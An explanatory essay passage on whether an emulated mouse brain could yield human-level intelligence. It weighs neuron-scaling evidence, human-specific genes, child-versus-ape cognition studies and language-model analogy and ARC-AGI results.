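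Pașca said you can't really tell by looking at the mice without a cortex that anything is wrong, although closer testing showed mild problems with fine movement, working memory and social behaviour. Forecasters chose the mouse largely for its neocortex, but much of what a mouse does apparently doesn't depend on it. An emulated mouse could therefore behave convincingly even if the model of its cortex was poor, so researchers would have to test it on tasks that mice without a cortex fail.

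### Comparing how the circuits learn

Almost all these comparisons are of adult structure or of how neurons respond over a few seconds. Differences in learning would matter more for AGI, and structure alone doesn't reveal them. According to The Transmitter's *in vivo veritas*, human cortical neurons and circuits take years to mature, compared with a few weeks in mice. Perhaps the same learning rules run for longer in humans, which AI developers could imitate with more training. Or the rules may change during those years in ways that don't occur in mice.

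Researchers could start by giving the same patterns of stimulation to matching types of neuron from mice, macaques and humans, and measuring how the synapses change over several hours. Macaque tissue would help rule out features that humans share with monkeys that can't do relational matching. Human tissue from surgery would have to match the animal tissue in brain region and stage of life.

A mouse emulation with working plasticity would allow a more direct test. Researchers could replace one feature of its cortex at a time with the human version, such as the dendrites, the proportion of interneurons or the learning rule, while keeping the number of neurons the same. They would then train each version on relational matching and test it with new shapes. If the version with human dendrites learned the task and the original didn't, they would enlarge the original and train it more. If it then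 caught up, human dendrites would only make learning more efficient, and engineers could use the mouse's design instead. If it still failed at a thousand times its original size, that would be strong evidence that human dendrites add something to the computation.

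## Whether human abilities came from scale, a new mechanism or culture

A mouse emulation would be much more useful if a large enough mouse brain would reason like a human's than if humans have something that mice lack at any size. Nobody can test this yet, so people argue from how humans got their abilities, and they give three main accounts.

If human abilities came from scale, a human brain works on the same principles as other mammals' brains and just has many more neurons. A mouse emulation would then contain most of the principles of general intelligence. If the abilities came from a new mechanism, as *Darwin's mistake* argues, evolution gave human brains something extra, such as a way to link roles to the things that fill them. The emulation would then contain only what that mechanism builds on. If the abilities came from culture, people are intelligent mainly because of what they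 learn from others, especially through language. The emulation might then contain much of the learning machinery, but none of what people learn from each other.

| Account | What a mouse emulation would contain | What engineers would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Most of the principles | A way to enlarge the design |
| New mechanism | The base | The mechanism itself |
| Culture and language | Perhaps much of the learning machinery | Human language and knowledge, and a learner that can absorb them |

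More than one of these explanations could be true. For example, a child may need a large brain to learn a language, and then need the language to reason well.

### Counting neurons

The best evidence for scale comes from counting neurons. Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, compared the brains of rodents, primates and insect-eaters such as moles. Her method turns brain tissue into a suspension of loose nuclei, which makes neurons much easier to count. From the data on other primates, she predicted that a 1.5 kg primate brain would have 93 billion neurons. A human brain of that weight has 86 billion, so on this measure humans are ordinary primates with unusually large brains. The fit is looser for the cortex, where she predicted 25 billion neurons and humans have 16 billion.

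Rodents follow a different rule. If M is the mass of the brain and N is its number of neurons, then:

Rodents: M ∝ N^1.55

Primates: M ∝ N^1.06

A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons as another is therefore about 35 times as heavy (10^1.55 ≈ 35), while a primate brain is only about 11 times as heavy. Herculano-Houzel attributes this to rodent neurons, including their branches, being bigger in brains that have more of them, whereas primate neurons stay about the same size. By the rodent rule, a 1.5 kg brain would have only 12 billion neurons, and a brain with 86 billion would weigh 35 kg. The largest known brains, those of sperm whales, weigh up to about 9 kg.

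She thinks neuron count explains intelligence better than brain size. A capybara, a giant rodent, has a 75 g brain, while a capuchin monkey's weighs 52 g. But the monkey has about 1.1 billion neurons in its cortex, compared with the capybara's 0.3 billion, and behaves much more flexibly. She suggests that humans differ from other animals only in how far their abilities go and how they combine them. Humans have about three times as many neurons as gorillas, and she thinks tripling an already large number could have a much bigger effect than tripling a small one. This last claim is speculation, because she has no measurements of how ability grows with the number of neurons.

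Some results don't fit a simple link between neuron count and ability. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave 18 macaques and baboons tests designed for apes, and the monkeys did about as well as apes with much larger brains. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens. These tests may be too easy to show the benefits of extra neurons.

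Whales are a harder case. Herculano-Houzel cites an estimate that the false killer whale has about 11 billion neurons in its cortex, compared with 11.5 billion for humans by the same method. She expected a proper count to find perhaps 3 billion in the whale. But in 2014, Heidi Mortensen and colleagues estimated that the long-finned pilot whale, a close relative, has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, more than twice as many as a human. If that estimate is right, the number of cortical neurons can't explain human abilities by itself.

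### Enlarging a mouse

A computer model doesn't have to fit inside a skull, so the 35 kg figure doesn't rule out enlarging a mouse emulation. But the difference between the two rules is still a problem, because it reflects a difference in wiring.

In a larger brain, each neuron needs longer branches to reach the same share of the other neurons. Primates seem to avoid much of this extra wiring by connecting distant regions more sparsely. According to Herculano-Houzel's later review in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), the number of neurons that send fibres out of a primate's grey matter grows only as N^0.84, where N is the number of neurons in the cortex. With ten times as many neurons, a primate cortex has about seven times as many of these long-range connections, so most of the added wiring is local.

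To enlarge a mouse's cortex a thousandfold, engineers would have to decide how the wiring should change with size, because a single mouse's connectome shows it at only one size. They could compare mice with larger rodents and small monkeys, or try several plans and see which worked. The scaling rules for rodents and primates clearly differ. *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification* reports an exponent for cortical volume of 1.54–1.76 in rodents and 0.78–1.16 in primates (95% confidence intervals).

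Even if scale explains the difference between humans and other primates, it may not explain the difference between humans and mice. The scale account predicts that an enlarged monkey brain would be much like a human brain, but an enlarged mouse brain would also need some of the features that primates evolved.

### Six million years

People who favour scale also point out that humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor only about 6 million years ago. At 25 years per generation, that is about 240,000 generations, which seems too few for evolution to build a complicated new mechanism and integrate it with the rest of the brain. Making an existing structure grow for longer is much easier. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* suggests that energy limited brain growth in other apes, since neurons use a lot of it, and that human ancestors somehow overcame this limit.

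The argument is stronger against a complicated mechanism than against a simple one. A small genetic change that affects how every cortical neuron develops could spread in far fewer generations and still change what the cortex can do.

It is also weak evidence about mice, whose ancestors separated from ours roughly 90 million years ago, about 15 times as long ago as those of chimpanzees. If the important boundary is between monkeys and apes, as Thompson and Flemming concluded from the relational matching experiments, then the mechanism is older than the split between humans and chimpanzees, and chimpanzees would have it but mice wouldn't.

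Some abilities may be too recent for either scale or a new mechanism to explain well. Zador and colleagues quote Moravec's guess that abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. People already had brains about as large as ours 100,000 years ago. If he was right, something other than brain size must have changed, and culture can change much faster than genes.

### Genes that change how the cortex develops

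If human abilities came from a new mechanism, some of the genes behind it should be unique to humans. Geneticists have found several genes that humans have and chimpanzees lack. One of the best known, *ARHGAP11B*, supports the scale account because its main effect is to add neurons. It increases the number of cells that go on to produce cortical neurons. When Marta Florio and colleagues switched it on in mouse embryos in 2015, the cortex produced more of these cells and sometimes began to fold, as a human's does.

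*SRGAP2C* is probably a better candidate for a new mechanism. It is a partial copy of an older gene, *SRGAP2*, and interferes with the original. As a result, synapses take longer to mature and neurons form more of them. In 2021, Ewoud Schmidt and colleagues reported that when they gave mice the human gene, pyramidal cells in the upper layers of the cortex received more connections, both from their neighbours and from distant parts of the cortex. The mice were also better at learning to tell textures apart with their whiskers.

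One human gene improved learning here, but telling textures apart doesn't require reasoning about relations. The result also doesn't show that the gene introduced a new kind of computation. The gene works in an otherwise ordinary mouse, which suggests that it adjusts a design that mice and humans share.

That would make mouse emulation more promising. Researchers could emulate a mouse that carried the human gene and compare it with a normal one. If most of the important differences are adjustments like this, a mouse emulation would contain more than the base, and engineers would need to find the human settings. But a list of known genes can't show that nothing else is missing, because many differences between humans and chimpanzees are in how genes are regulated rather than which genes are present.

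Slower synapse maturation may also matter for culture, because it could give children more years in which learning from other people shapes the wiring of their cortex.

### Young children and apes

The best-known evidence for culture comes from Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. They gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The apes lived in sanctuaries in Africa and Indonesia. The children could talk but were years away from school.

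Ten tasks dealt with the physical world, such as following a reward as cups moved around or choosing a tool that would work. The other six were social, such as following someone's gaze or copying the solution to a problem. If humans simply have more general intelligence, the children should have been ahead on both kinds of task, but if humans have special skills for learning from other people, the children should have been ahead mainly on the social ones.

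| Share of answers correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Theory of mind | 65% | 40% | 36% |

The children matched the chimpanzees on physical tasks and scored twice as high on social ones. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans evolved special social skills that emerge early in life, and that children use them to learn everything else from their culture.

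Much of the gap in average social scores comes from the social learning scale, which had only three trials. Without that scale, the children lead the chimpanzees by 20 percentage points instead of 38. Herrmann and colleagues say that apes often prefer to solve a problem in their own way, so a low score may partly reflect a preference.

The tie on causality is also misleading. The chimpanzees did much better than the children at using a stick to reach a reward (74% against 23%), but each participant got only one attempt. On the other three causal tasks, which included working out from a noise where food was hidden, the children averaged 80% and the chimpanzees 63%. Herrmann and colleagues accept that humans might therefore be distinctive in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. This is close to what Penn and colleagues argued a year later, so the experiment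 fits the new-mechanism account almost as well as the culture account.

This comparison between chimpanzees and children is weaker evidence against scale than it looks. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children had had little time to learn with their larger brains. A bigger network might need to train for longer before it outperforms a smaller one.

### Objections to the comparison

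de Waal, Boesch and Horner (2008), in *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes*, object that only the children were tested by a member of their own species. The children also sat with a parent and heard spoken instructions, while the apes were alone. Chimpanzees readily learn from other chimpanzees, and wild groups have their own traditions.

Herrmann and colleagues reply that the parents and instructions would have helped with the physical tasks too, so they can't explain why the children did better only on the social ones. The children were also shyer with the experimenters than the apes were, and the one study that had compared human and ape demonstrators found no difference. Their reply answers the objection about species fairly well, though one study is limited evidence.

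Upbringing is harder to dismiss. Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, argue that psychologists compare apes and children who have led completely different lives. WPSU (2017) quotes their claim that every direct comparison that found humans superior failed to match the two groups' testing environments and test preparation. A German two-year-old has spent thousands of hours with adults who point at things, name them and show how they work. If culture makes people intelligent, researchers want to measure the effect of this experience, but comparing a child who had it with an ape who didn't can't separate that effect from biology.

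### How much the learner matters

Supporters of the culture account disagree about what a child is born with. Michael Tomasello, one of Herrmann's co-authors, thinks evolution gave humans special skills for cooperating, communicating and learning from others. These skills let each generation build on what earlier ones worked out. The 2007 paper says that a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few distinctively human skills.

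Cecilia Heyes goes further in her 2018 book *Cognitive Gadgets*, arguing that children also learn the skills they use to learn from others, including imitation and understanding other minds. She compares these skills to reading, which is too recent to have evolved but changes how a person's brain works. She thinks genes contribute smaller things, such as a friendlier temperament, a tendency to attend to faces and voices, and more powerful general learning.

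A mouse emulation would be more useful if Heyes is right, because engineers could probably supply the attention and temperament by adjusting what the emulation finds rewarding, and the general learning by enlarging it. If Tomasello is right, they would also have to add a set of evolved social skills. Dogs are some evidence that evolution can produce some of these skills without a large brain. According to Herrmann and colleagues, dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones, probably because people have bred them to live in human company.

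*The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, a 2015 essay on LessWrong, takes the culture account to an extreme. It claims that an adult mind is 99.999% "a cultural/memetic construct", but gives no method for calculating that figure. Like Bostrom, the essay treats the cortex as a general learning system. A critic replies in the comments that the same regions do the same jobs in almost everyone, which suggests that much of the design is inborn. The essayist answers that small, short-lived animals rely more on inborn circuits because they have less time to learn. Rabbits, for example, depend on their cortex for movement much less than large primates do. Mice are smaller and shorter-lived than rabbits, so even if mouse cortex can learn in general ways, a mouse may rarely use it to do so.

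Human culture alone can't make just any brain intelligent. In 1931, the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a baby chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their infant son. Over nine months, she kept up with him in many ways but never learned to speak. Later apes learned to use signs or symbols, but none came close to a child's language, even though a chimpanzee's cortex is far larger than a mouse's. Something in the learner must also differ, whether its brain size, its brain mechanisms or its interest in other people.

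### Language models as a test

Language models offer a test of these accounts that doesn't depend on animals. Their designers gave them a general learning method and a lot of text, but no component specifically for analogies. If reasoning about roles requires a special built-in mechanism, language models should be bad at it.

Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak (a co-author of *Darwin's mistake*) and Hongjing Lu ran the best-known early test in 2023. They gave GPT-3 several kinds of analogy problem, including grids of digits with one missing and letter strings. In a letter-string problem, for example, GPT-3 had to work out what "i j k l" should change to if "a b c d" changes to "a b c e". It matched or beat university students on most of the problems. It was worse at matching stories by their causal structure, and it gave nonsensical answers when asked how to move gumballs from one bowl to another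 with household objects.

Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell suspected that GPT-3 was relying on familiar patterns. In 2024, they gave people and models letter-string problems with a shuffled alphabet, in which the letter after "a" might not be "b". People still did well, while GPT-3 and GPT-4 did much worse. Webb and colleagues replied in 2025 that these problems also require counting along an unfamiliar list, which the models were bad at. When they let GPT-4 write and run code to do the counting, it did about as well as people.

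In another 2025 study, Yukang Yang, Webb and colleagues gave Llama 3, an open model from Meta, sequences of arbitrary words that followed a pattern such as ABA or ABB. They found that early layers replaced each word with something like a variable that represented its place in the pattern. Later layers predicted the next variable, and the last ones looked up the word that belonged to it. This resembles the way LISA keeps roles separate from their fillers, but nobody designed it into Llama 3, which learned it while predicting text.

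The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI tests make it harder to rely on familiar patterns. In the first version, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. In 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on this version, at $0.52 per puzzle. Developers have had examples of these puzzles since 2019, so they have had time to train for them.

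ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, tests models in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. The best model scored 0.5% at its release. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with the test's standard software for connecting models to it. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with different software that used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in view. The 62.7% score is fairer for comparing models, but the gap between the two scores shows how much a model's performance can depend on the software around it.

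These results are strong evidence against the idea that reasoning about relations needs a component that engineers can only get from a human brain, because general-purpose learning on a large enough scale has produced a good deal of such reasoning. The results support the weaker objection to mouse emulation, that a mouse lacks something important but engineers can get it elsewhere.

But they don't show that an enlarged mouse brain would learn to reason. Language models learned from text written by people who could already reason about relations. Almost every sentence in it marks who did what to whom, and it includes huge numbers of analogies, proofs and explanations. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion word fragments, probably thousands of times as many words as a child hears by the age of thirteen. A mouse with a larger brain would still get no such data.

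A transformer is also a different kind of learner from mouse cortex. Its attention step lets it compare any word in its context directly with any other, which may make it easier to learn to keep roles and fillers apart. Nobody knows whether mouse cortex can make such comparisons, or would learn to if it were a thousand times larger and trained on text. Even if it could, engineers would still be using human language to produce an ability that language models already have, so the emulation's main contribution would be to show how to learn that ability from much less data.
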